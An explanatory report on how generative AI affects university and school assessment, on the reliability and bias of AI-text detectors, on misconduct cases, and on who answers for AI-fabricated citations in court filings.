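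The Office for Students also reports that students often don't know whether or how they may use AI in an assessment. Universities usually cannot prove whether a student followed the rules. According to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026), students described classmates finishing assessed work in minutes and getting marks similar to those of people who worked unaided. In a blog post on the research, two senior figures at the Office for Students and Advance HE add that some students felt pressure to use AI because it seemed the most reliable way to get a good grade, even when they doubted it would help them learn.

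A study like this can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because people who volunteer to talk to a regulator about AI are not a random sample, and stories about classmates are second-hand. But the central finding doesn't depend on those stories, because the blind tests show that AI can do much of the work.

The regulator now expects universities to show that their assessments measure students' own knowledge and skills. It thinks the most effective way to do this will often be secure assessment, which gives good grounds to believe that a student worked unaided or only with permitted help. It also supports tasks that allow AI, if they still test what the course is meant to teach. Josh Fleming, its director of strategy, called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment". EconoTimes reports that a university that fails to meet the requirements could face extra conditions on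 its registration, fines or the suspension of public funding.

Some academics reacted angrily. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said that pushing a return to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do, according to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026). But the regulator did not ask for exams everywhere. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once, in a passage about the range of secure formats at the University of Melbourne. He worries that lecturers will use the guidance as an excuse to undo decades of reform and stop marking coursework. His worry is fair, because lecturers who are short of time have an obvious reason to read the guidance that way.

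McVitty's criticism is harder to answer. She finds the conclusions fairly obvious and thinks universities need more help with how to change than with what to change. Most are redesigning assessment with little money, no roadmap and opposition from some of their own staff. The regulator and Advance HE accept in their blog post that heavy-handed intervention could constrain innovation, but a university that fears a fine may well choose the closed-book exam because it is the easiest format to defend.

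### Does writing with AI reduce learning?

Essays are also supposed to teach. Fixing how universities mark them will be enough only if students learn just as much when they write with AI.

The best-known evidence that students learn less when they write with AI is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used neither. In a fourth session with 18 of the participants, ChatGPT users wrote unaided and unaided writers used ChatGPT. Kosmyna and colleagues reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. They also reported that ChatGPT users did not fully recover when they then wrote unaided. The researchers called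 the effect "cognitive debt".

The evidence that handing work to a tool builds up a "cognitive debt" is weak. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study designed like *Your Brain on ChatGPT* would need about 159 participants. Some of that study's results rest on two to four essays per group, and it reports one comparison from the fourth session in opposite directions in different places. The comment also points out that weaker brain connectivity doesn't have to mean less thinking, because it can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. Participants who relied on a search engine could quote their essays as well as those who used no tool, which counts against the idea that relying on a tool builds up a debt.

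Stanković and colleagues note that the interviewers asked about perceived authorship, and the ChatGPT users may have reported less ownership of their essays because they had in fact written less of them. This may also explain the finding on quoting, since people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. But someone can forget every sentence of an essay and still understand its argument.

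Two experiments that Ansari describes give better reasons for concern, though neither was about essays. In the first, nearly 1,000 secondary-school students in Türkiye practised mathematics. Those with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during practice but about 17% worse on an unaided exam in the same session. Students who used a version set up as a tutor, with guardrails, did even better during practice and showed no such drop on the exam. In the second experiment, 120 students studied either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% of the answers right and the others got 68.5%. Only 85 of the 120 took that test, so the difference might partly reflect which students took it.

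The best experiment on essays found a benefit from allowing AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They allowed some students, chosen at random, to use AI and forbade the rest. About 70% of those allowed to use it did. All the students then took a test without help, and a week later they took another and wrote a second essay unaided.

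| Outcome | Effect of being allowed AI |
|---|---|
| First essay, written with AI available | +0.34 standard deviations in quality |
| Unaided test straight afterwards | +7.2 points, from 56.3% |
| Unaided test a week later | +3.9 points, from 50.0% |
| Unaided essay a week later | +0.24 standard deviations in quality |

Most AI users mainly asked ChatGPT to explain things, but about 9%, or roughly seven students, used it to do the work for them. They also wrote better first essays than the students without AI, but the essays they wrote unaided a week later were no better. If the first essay had been a take-home assignment, they would have received marks for learning they did not keep. This comparison is much less certain than the main result because the group was so small and students chose how to use AI.

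The results conflict less than they seem to, because Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time. Students used AI to spend less of that time writing and more reading, and they had a financial reason to do well on the tests. A student at home can stop working as soon as the essay is finished. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve for them, and later did worse on supervised questions that tested retention. So AI may help students learn more per hour but also lead them to study for fewer hours.

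The effect of AI on learning probably also depends on the user's experience. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not junior ones. In another study they cite, software developers who learned a new tool with AI's help scored substantially worse on an unaided test. People who already know a subject can compare a model's draft with what they would have written, but most students are more like the junior lawyers.

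### Changing the instructions or changing the task

Many universities first responded by telling students how much AI they could use. Some use a traffic-light system, with red for no AI, amber for some and green for any. The AI Assessment Scale has five levels, from no AI to creative exploration with it. Ansari found named categories like these in 31 of 55 policy and guidance documents, though the sample was not random and nearly half of it came from the UK.

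Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk Is Cheap*, distinguish discursive changes, which alter only what teachers say to students, from structural changes, which alter the task itself, for example by having students write part of it in a supervised class. A student can ignore an instruction not to use AI in a take-home essay, and the teacher usually can't tell. If the teacher then treats the mark as evidence of unaided ability, the instruction has made matters slightly worse, because it makes the mark seem more reliable than it is.

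This argument is convincing about validity, but instructions have other uses. Honest students can use them to see which kinds of help are likely to stop them learning, and misconduct panels can apply them as definite rules. The regulator found that students are often confused, which suggests many would welcome this guidance. Corbin, Dawson and Liu reply that time spent wording policies is time not spent changing assessments. A page of clear guidance seems to take little time, but a five-level scale that every lecturer must apply to every task takes more. A finer scale also gives lecturers more ways to differ, and *The perfect storm*, a report on UK universities, warns that variation between modules can lead to inconsistent treatment of students on the same degree.

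Changing the task is not always enough either. Ansari separates friction, which makes AI harder to use or its answers worse, from assurance, which gives positive evidence of the student's own ability. He applies the distinction to five versions of an assignment on the psychologist Albert Bandura's social learning theory.

| Version | What the student does | Evidence of the student's own ability |
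|---|---|---|
| Ordinary essay | Describes the theory in 500 words | None, since AI does this easily |
| Comparison | Uses two set studies to judge whether Bandura or a rival better explains a supplied case | None, since AI can draft a plausible answer |
| Process portfolio | Submits a question, search strategy, annotated sources, plan, drafts and reflection | Some, but a student can reconstruct the stages afterwards |
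| AI critique | Finds and corrects the errors in an AI-written account | Some, but AI can also write the critique |
| Essay and oral defence | Writes with any tools, then answers questions about specific choices | Good, because of the questioning |

The comparison changes the structure of the task and is a better assignment than the ordinary essay, but it only makes AI harder to use, as does asking for local data or personal reflection. Today's models can handle most tasks tied to a particular context if the student supplies that context. Some educators argue that AI struggles with such tasks, but Ansari notes that their evidence dates from 2023. His framework is a reasoned proposal that nobody has yet tested in real courses.

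### Supervised exams and AI glasses

A supervised exam is the most familiar way to check that students' work is their own, and a few invigilators can watch hundreds of students. Its main drawback is that it leaves out extended writing. A three-hour exam can test whether a student can recall a theory and argue about it, but not whether they can follow a question through the literature for six weeks, notice that their first answer was wrong and rewrite it. Supervised writing sessions spread over several weeks would preserve some of this, but they would require rooms and staff time.

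Exams also have to be fair to disabled students, some of whom need extra time, rest breaks or software that reads text aloud or takes dictation. Ansari warns that blanket bans on AI can cut students off from assistive technology they depend on. Assessment can be secure without a blanket ban, but staff have to decide which aids they can permit and still test the intended skill. A history exam could allow dictation software, for example, but not a program that turns a few spoken words into full paragraphs.

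Supervision over a webcam is a poor substitute. Ansari finds little peer-reviewed evidence that it catches misconduct.

AI glasses could now help students cheat even in exam halls. They look like ordinary glasses but can contain a camera and a small display or speaker, so a wearer could photograph a question and receive an answer. Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports that South China Agricultural University disciplined several students who had taken smart glasses and other devices into final exams. Students there described stricter checks, especially on black-framed glasses. Jung's *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (2026) reports that South Korean universities are rewriting their exam rules after a string of similar cases.

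Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) quotes an assessment expert's warning that wearable AI has dealt a death blow to exams as we know them, which seems exaggerated for now. Cheating with glasses is still harder than cheating on a take-home essay, because students need the equipment and the nerve to risk being searched. But checks will get harder as the glasses look more ordinary, and invigilators cannot ban all spectacles or hearing aids, because some students need them to take the exam. Universities that move all assessment into exam halls could have to redesign it again within a few years.

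### Oral exams

An oral exam, or viva, tests understanding more directly than an essay does, because the examiner can ask why the student chose one study over another and follow up on the answer. It also suits extended writing, because a student can spend weeks on a dissertation with whatever tools they like and then explain it in person. Ansari recommends questions that students cannot predict and that match what the course is meant to teach. If the questions are the same every year, students can rehearse answers that a model wrote.

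A 15-minute viva for each of 300 students takes one examiner 75 hours, before breaks and scheduling. Marking their essays at 20 minutes each takes 100 hours. Replacing the essays with vivas could therefore save time, but adding a viva to every essay would increase the work by three-quarters. Questioning only a random sample of students would take less time and might deter cheating, but it would give no direct evidence about the rest.

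Wright and Ji (2026) warn in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* that universities risk rewarding the "gift of the gab" without teaching students to speak. This is also a problem of validity, because a confident speaker may get a higher mark than a shy one who understands the subject better. Students who stammer, are very anxious or are working in a second language could also do worse for reasons unrelated to the subject. Universities can reduce the effect by letting students practise, giving them time to think and marking what they say separately from how they say it. Some students will still need an alternative, such as typing their answers in the examiner's presence.

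### Two lanes

The University of Sydney's two-lane model combines secure and open assessment across a whole degree. In the secure lane, staff supervise students in person and control which tools they use. In the open lane, students may use AI with guidance from teachers. Assignments can be open as long as the secure ones together cover what a graduate must be able to do. The University of Bath similarly requires each assessment either to exclude AI in a closed setting or to assume that students will use it.

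Sydney's model improves on a graded scale because it has no middle category that depends on students obeying an instruction nobody can enforce. Universities seem to be moving this way. In interviews presented by Wonkhe (2026), leaders at more than 28 universities described a shift from traffic-light scales to a choice between open and closed assessment. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) proposes a third kind of task, which requires AI so that students learn to criticise and verify its output. Sydney's open lane could include such tasks.

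Dividing marks between open assignments and secure assessments is difficult. If open assignments carry most of the marks, a degree result will still depend mainly on work that shows little about the student. If they carry very few, students will concentrate on the secure assessments and neglect the long essays and projects that open assignments were supposed to protect. Universities could require students to pass the secure assessments whatever they score elsewhere. This would protect the minimum standard, but the difference between a good degree and an excellent one would still depend partly on AI-assisted work.

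### School coursework

In English schools, exams already decide most grades in GCSEs, taken at 16, but some A-level courses, taken at 18, keep a long piece of coursework. In history, this is an essay worth 20% of the grade. Teachers have to confirm that the work is the pupil's own, but reading only the finished essay no longer gives them much basis for doing so.

School teachers have an advantage over most lecturers because they see the same pupils several times a week. A teacher who has watched a pupil plan the essay in class and questioned them about their sources has real evidence of what they understand. This takes lesson time, and it favours pupils in small classes. Moving the marks into exams would not stop pupils from cheating with devices. In England, offences involving devices are the most common kind of student malpractice in exams, and Ofqual's chief regulator has warned that smart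 glasses could be the next device used to cheat, according to The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026).

Most homework doesn't count towards a qualification, so its main purpose is practice. In the Turkish experiment, students using AI did better on the practice problems but learned less from them. A teacher looking only at the practice would have thought AI was helping, while a short unaided test on the same material would have shown that the students had learned less.

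*Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a course built on this idea, in which weekly closed-book tests replaced the lectures. Students could prepare with AI but took the tests without it. AI agents drafted the materials and did a first round of marking, and the instructor reviewed every draft before students saw it. This makes frequent testing more practical, although short tests suit mathematics better than learning to write a long essay. A pupil learning to write essays might draft one at home with any help they like, then rewrite one of its paragraphs in class from memory.

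## How AI use is detected and misconduct proved

Many courses still set take-home essays and limit how students may use AI in them. A lecturer who suspects a student of exceeding those limits needs evidence, and often starts with a detector, software that estimates from a text's wording whether a model produced it.

### From words to a score

A detector gives a text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and labels it AI-generated if the score reaches a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more AI text but produces more false positives.

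Detectors calculate the score in different ways. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three of them in 2026, GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it. If the *i*-th of *N* words has probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

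Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gave every word a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. AI text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose likely words. Burstiness is how much predictability varies within a text, and it tends to be higher in human writing.

Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers. Their developers gave each program large numbers of texts labelled as human or AI and adjusted it until it could tell the two apart. Pangram's developers also look for human texts that it mistakes for AI and train it further on those.

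Neither method finds a source. In a plagiarism case, software points to a published passage, and a panel can compare it with the student's. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, recalls that nobody could argue with a matched sentence and a publication date. He now sells software that documents the writing process, so he has a commercial interest in criticising detectors, but he is right about the difference. A match can mislead, since the student may have quoted the passage properly, but anyone can check this by reading both texts, while a student accused because of a score has no source to check.

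Turnitin's score is also easy to misread. It is the percentage of the text that the software classes as AI-generated, so a score of 100% does not mean that the essay is certainly AI-generated.

### Polished drafts and edited drafts

A polished human draft and an edited AI draft can look much alike, and a detector analyzes only the final text.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested AI detection on 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each abstract to improve its prose, and separately had it write a new abstract from the article. For papers from 2013–15, the detector Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts, 64% of the rewritten ones and 97% of the new ones. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that the model wrote the whole abstract,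 rather than rewriting the researchers' own, by only about 1.5. Pangram was good at detecting that a model had changed the wording, but not at identifying how much of the work the model had done.

Karr and colleagues use the rewriting to represent permitted editing, and conclude that honest editing now carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a tool that disguises AI text. Their conclusion holds only where the rules allow rewriting. Their instructions asked for better, more human-sounding prose with at least some changes, which goes well beyond fixing grammar, and many lecturers would forbid it. The experiment doesn't show how often detectors flag a text after an ordinary grammar check.

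Pangram also flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry ones. It flagged no theology abstracts from 2013–15, so a likelier explanation is that some theologians now write with AI. Karr and colleagues instead take the difference between subjects as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across them.

No detector can find an argument that a student got from a chatbot and wrote up in their own words.

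### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A department runs it on 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by AI. The detector flags 180 of those 200 and 8 of the 800 human essays, so 8 of the 188 flagged students are innocent. If fewer students use AI, the share of flagged students who are innocent rises quickly.

| AI-written essays in 1,000 | AI-written essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are false |
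|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 50 | 45 | 9.5 | 17%, or about one in six |
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |

If π is the share of essays that AI wrote, the probability that a flagged essay is AI-written is

$$P(\text{AI}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.01\,(1-\pi)}$$

Mount Royal University's *Advisory* uses the same two error rates to warn staff that this probability can be below 50% or above 95%, and that the university cannot tell which because it doesn't know how many students used AI. Turnitin's data allow a rough estimate. Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators* reports that between October 2025 and February 2026, Turnitin rated 14.8% of English-language submissions as at least 80% AI-generated. If that share of submissions did involve AI, about one flag in 17 would be false. The estimate is slightly circular because the 14.8%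 comes from a detector. It also may not apply to any one class, since every flag would be false in a class where nobody used AI.

Small error rates also add up over a degree. With a 1% false positive rate, a student who submits 40 honest essays has a chance of 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a detector that wrongly flags a student's style once is likely to do so again. Fewer students would then get a false flag, but some would get several. *AI and academic misconduct*, by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a possible example. Software flagged two essays by an autistic student, whose institution eventually found no misconduct in either case. A panel should therefore be wary of treating a second flag as confirmation of the first.

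### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Whether 1% is a fair guess depends on the detector. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors on 1,992 human texts from before 2020, including reviews, news, novels and résumés, and on matching texts from four AI models. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by established writers, on AI text written from a short prompt, and on AI text that imitated a particular author.

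| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 | Human text flagged, 2026 | AI text missed, 2026 | AI imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 4% | Under 1% | 18% |

The 2025 figures use a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges cover the four models.

The best detectors are now very good at recognising ordinary AI text, and the common claim that detectors don't work is out of date. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. At that rate, a student's chance of being falsely flagged at least once over 40 essays would be under 1%, compared with 33% if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human essays. Perfect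 scores on small samples are weaker evidence. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human text would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on Epoch's human passages.

A general-purpose chatbot is no substitute for these tools. When Karr and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano as a detector, it flagged 47% of the original abstracts from 2013–15, before ChatGPT existed.

Detectors achieve their low false positive rates partly by missing more AI text. In the test with 5,000 human abstracts, Pangram missed 27% to 45% of the AI-rewritten ones, depending on the field, and the share also varied greatly with the model that rewrote them. A detector that works well this year may therefore do worse when students switch to a new model.

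A detector's false positive rate also depends on which verdicts a university acts on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT came out. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". But GPTZero's false positives became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence.

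Rewriting tools, often called humanizers, alter AI text so that detectors don't flag it. How well they work depends on the tool and the detector. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer AI texts after one such tool had rewritten them, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. When Karr and colleagues used a different tool, neither detector caught more than 4% of the AI text. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning, so students who use these tools may also be handing in worse work. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, points out that some companies sell both to people checking for AI use and to people hiding it. Grammarly, for example, offers teachers an authorship checker in the same app that will "humanise" a generated text.

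Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI tested Turnitin, the detector that many universities use, so universities can't assume that the best of these figures apply to it.

### Writers in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias is a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Critics such as Goldbach still cite it. The errors probably occurred because people writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which make their text predictable (low in perplexity).

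The 61% figure is obsolete as a guide to a classifier from 2026, but it would be rash to assume that bias against non-native writers has gone away. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, report that Pangram has no such bias, although they are assessing their own company's product. The single false positive among 5,000 scientific abstracts is also mildly reassuring, since many scientists write in English as a second language. But abstracts usually go through more editing than student essays, and the tests by Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Karr and colleagues did not look at non-native writers separately. University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites two papers from 2025 that still found bias.

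Even an unbiased detector would probably flag these students more often, because they have more reason to use AI to translate or polish their own work. The detector may correctly identify wording supplied by a model, but it cannot show whether the student had permission to use one.

### What experienced readers notice

Lecturers also rely on their own judgement. The markers at Reading who missed 94% of GPT-4's exam answers did not know they were being tested. People who know AI writing well and are looking for it do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, asked five readers who often wrote with ChatGPT to label 300 articles as human or AI. The readers' majority vote was wrong about only one article.

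A university can rarely ask five such readers to look at an essay. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) cites the same research as showing that individual experts can have false positive rates of 4% or more. At 4%, a lecturer reading 800 honest essays would wrongly suspect 32 students. Human readers do have the advantage that they can give reasons for their suspicion, such as an argument the student never mentioned in class, and the student can respond to them.

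### What a fair finding requires

Universities in England and Wales decide these cases on the balance of probability, meaning misconduct must be more likely than not. In the example where AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000 essays, a flagged essay has an 83% chance of being AI-written, so the score alone would appear to meet the standard.

However, the 83% depends on a guess about how many students used AI, and it describes flagged students as a group. A panel that punished all of them would knowingly punish one in six wrongly, and it could not tell which ones from the score alone. A detector with almost no false positives would largely remove these objections, but a flag still would not prove misconduct. It shows at most that a model supplied some of the wording, while the charge is that the student used AI in a way the rules forbade.

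OIA's *Casework note* sets out what a university should do to fill that gap. The university should make clear which uses of AI are acceptable, and tell an accused student in writing which rule they may have broken and why it thinks so. The burden of proof is on the university. Before any meeting, it should share all its evidence, including detector reports. It should weigh any detector score against other evidence, such as notes, drafts and the student's own explanation, and consider whether a disability or writing in a second language could have led to the suspicion. It should give reasons for the finding and the penalty.

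Courts do not always require a school's rule on AI use to be in its official handbook. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), the parents of a Massachusetts high school student challenged his punishment for using AI in a history project. eWeek's *Parents' Legal Battle Over AI Cheating Backfires as Massachusetts Judge Defends School's Grade Penalty* notes that the handbook did not mention AI at the time. But The Decoder reports that the judge considered it enough that an English class had told students to disclose AI use. The project also cited a non-existent book by "Jane Doe", which is much better evidence than an AI detector's score because anyone can check whether the book exists. According to the law firm LCW, the court was deciding only whether to grant a preliminary injunction, so this was not a final ruling.

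A case in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) shows how a university can go wrong even when it looks beyond a detection score. Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment, and the university questioned the student in a viva. It recorded that the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had described using Google to find synonyms. The university also did not look at notes or drafts, which its procedures required, and did not ask whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA told the university to reconsider the AI allegation, but accepted its separate finding that the student had received too much help from another person.

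The main issue in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026) was whether the student had a proper chance to answer the accusation. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, wrote a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support programme. Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%. Newsday reports that the professor also thought the essay did not sound like Newby, or like any college student. Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that had both classed the essay as human-written. The university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, and the official who had issued the finding also rejected his appeal.

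The judge, Randy Sue Marber, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. The university had denied him the adviser promised in its code of conduct, ignored his detector results and offered an appeal that meant little because the same person decided it. After the finding, the professor emailed Newby that he had expected officials to reach their own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Marber did not rule that Newby had written the essay unaided or that Turnitin is unreliable. Newby's family told Newsday that they had spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, which few students could afford.

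The results from the other detectors were not strong evidence by themselves. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that of 500 articles Pangram had labelled AI, GPTZero classed 108 as human. A student who tries enough detectors will probably find one that classes the work as human, but a university that relies on one detector can hardly refuse to consider results from two others.

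Five days after the Newby decision, the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a much harsher penalty, the University of Minnesota's expulsion of doctoral student Haishan Yang for allegedly using AI in a remote exam. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that faculty saw signs of AI in his answers and that the court found substantial evidence for the university's decision. Yang denies the accusation. According to LCW, a federal court had already dismissed his claim that the hearing was unfair, because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and an appeal. Newby lacked several of these protections, which helps to explain why the courts upheld Yang's expulsion but not the order for Newby to attend a workshop.

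### Universities that have dropped detectors

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026. Davis, its vice provost, writes in his memo that staff ran 148,547 assessments through the tool in one term, so even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 false flags. That is a slight overestimate, because the 1% applies only to human-written work. He also reports that a third of the AI cases heard between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had no evidence except a detector's report. This shows how often staff treated a score as sufficient, not how many of the accused were innocent. Davis lists six other large American universities that have banned the tool in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State.

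Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025. The university had recorded nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to Y94 (2025). A senior official called those figures substantially overstated, but said the university had dismissed around a quarter of referrals after investigation. Some students waited six months for a decision while the university withheld their results. The University of Waterloo switched off the same tool in September 2025, citing unreliability and bias. Mashabane (2026) reports that some South African universities have stopped using detectors and many others do not accept a score as conclusive.

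Some universities have concerns about Turnitin that a more accurate detector would not resolve. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that Southampton declined to renew its contract over the use of students' work to train AI, an accusation Turnitin denies. University College London is reconsidering its use of Turnitin over similar concerns, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026). Other universities are still trying the technology. Fresno State's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection Pilot* made the tool available to instructors in 2025–26 to support conversations about academic integrity.

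When a university drops a detector, lecturers have the same suspicions but one less way to investigate them. Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* reports that the cancellation came mid-semester with very little warning, and that staff wanted more notice and more say. Davis advises lecturers to redesign their assessments so that at least some parts are secure, but this takes much longer than dropping a detector.

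## Who answers for errors in professional documents

A university must show that a student used AI before punishing them for it, but a judge who finds an invented case in a court filing does not need to know whether AI produced it. Anyone can check whether the case exists, and the lawyer who signed the filing must answer for it whether it came from a chatbot, a junior colleague or a bad memory. The person who signed may not always deserve the blame, however.

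### Four kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible for this mistake?" can mean four things. Someone causes an error if it would not have happened without their actions. They are at fault if they fell short of what they should have done. They are liable if they have to pay for the error or suffer some other penalty. They owe an explanation if others are entitled to ask them what went wrong. Accountability consists of liability and the duty to explain.

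Suppose a chatbot invents a case, a paralegal pastes it into a draft and a lawyer signs the draft. The chatbot and the paralegal both helped cause the error, while the lawyer is at fault for not checking it. The client may be liable despite doing nothing wrong. When lawyers in *Ader* filed briefs with false citations, the court made both the lawyers and their clients compensate the other side, according to American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*.

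### The argument from the signature

The usual case for holding signers responsible goes like this:

1. The signer could have checked the document.
2. The signer had a duty to check it.
3. By signing, the signer said that they had checked it.
4. So the signer answers for everything in it.

The US District Court for the District of Kansas, in *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), applied this reasoning to five lawyers who had signed the same two briefs. One of them had asked ChatGPT to play a judge and write an order in his client's favour, then used the cases and quotations it supplied. One case and several quotations did not exist, and other cases did not support his argument. The court applied Rule 11 of the federal court rules, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper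 basis in law.

| Signer | Part in the briefs | Penalty, besides a public admonishment |
|---|---|---|
| Main drafter | Used ChatGPT, checked nothing and told nobody | $5,000, loss of permission to appear in the case, and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
| Lead lawyer | Read neither brief | $3,000, and an order to set up checks at his firm |
| Senior colleague | Read neither brief and was abroad on holiday | $3,000 |
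| Local lawyer | Got the drafts on the day of the deadline and read them, but did not check the citations | $1,000 |
| Junior lawyer | Drafted other sections and made small edits to the drafter's work | None |

The junior could have looked up the cases, so the court found that he had broken the rule. But his superiors had told him to make limited edits and leave the substance alone, and the drafter had over thirty years' experience. To check the cases, he would have had to second-guess people who outranked him. The court considered this when it set the penalty, but not when it decided whether he had breached his duty.

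More often, a senior lawyer signs a junior's draft. The senior can check it and has a duty to, but nobody used to expect a partner to look up every case a competent junior cited. That was fairly sensible, because a junior who cited a non-existent case would usually have had to invent it, at the risk of their career. An honest junior using AI can now cite one by accident. A level of trust that was reasonable in 2020 may therefore be negligent now, even if the junior is just as good.

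A last-minute co-signer has less time to check. The local lawyer in Kansas said that none of the citations had drawn his attention, although he had caught a faulty one in an earlier filing. The problems in the main brief involved 11 cases, so a few hours with a legal database would probably have exposed them. Even a co-signer who gets a draft ten minutes before the deadline can refuse to sign it, as the court pointed out about the two lawyers who had read nothing. The argument's first premise should therefore say that the signer could have checked the document or declined to sign it.

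An employer's targets can make it impossible for a worker either to check a document properly or to refuse to sign it. A caseworker might have to approve 24 AI-drafted reports in an eight-hour day, when checking one properly takes 30 minutes. Checking them all would take 12 hours, and refusing to sign would mean losing the job. It would be harsh to say the caseworker had a duty to do what the employer had made impossible. By signing, the caseworker has still told readers that each report is reliable, and should at least have warned someone. But most of the fault lies with whoever set the target, especially if they knew how long a check takes.

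The argument works best as a rule that signers should be able to explain how any part of a document got there and should correct any part that is wrong. It does not establish that they are at fault for every error, and Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry.

### From one case to 2,334

Courts began to take fabricated citations seriously after *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so another lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief. Several of the cases it cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers said they could not find them, Schwartz got ChatGPT to produce text for the missing opinions, and LoDuca filed it. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them and wrote that "a fake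 opinion is not 'existing law'". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that other courts now quote this line.

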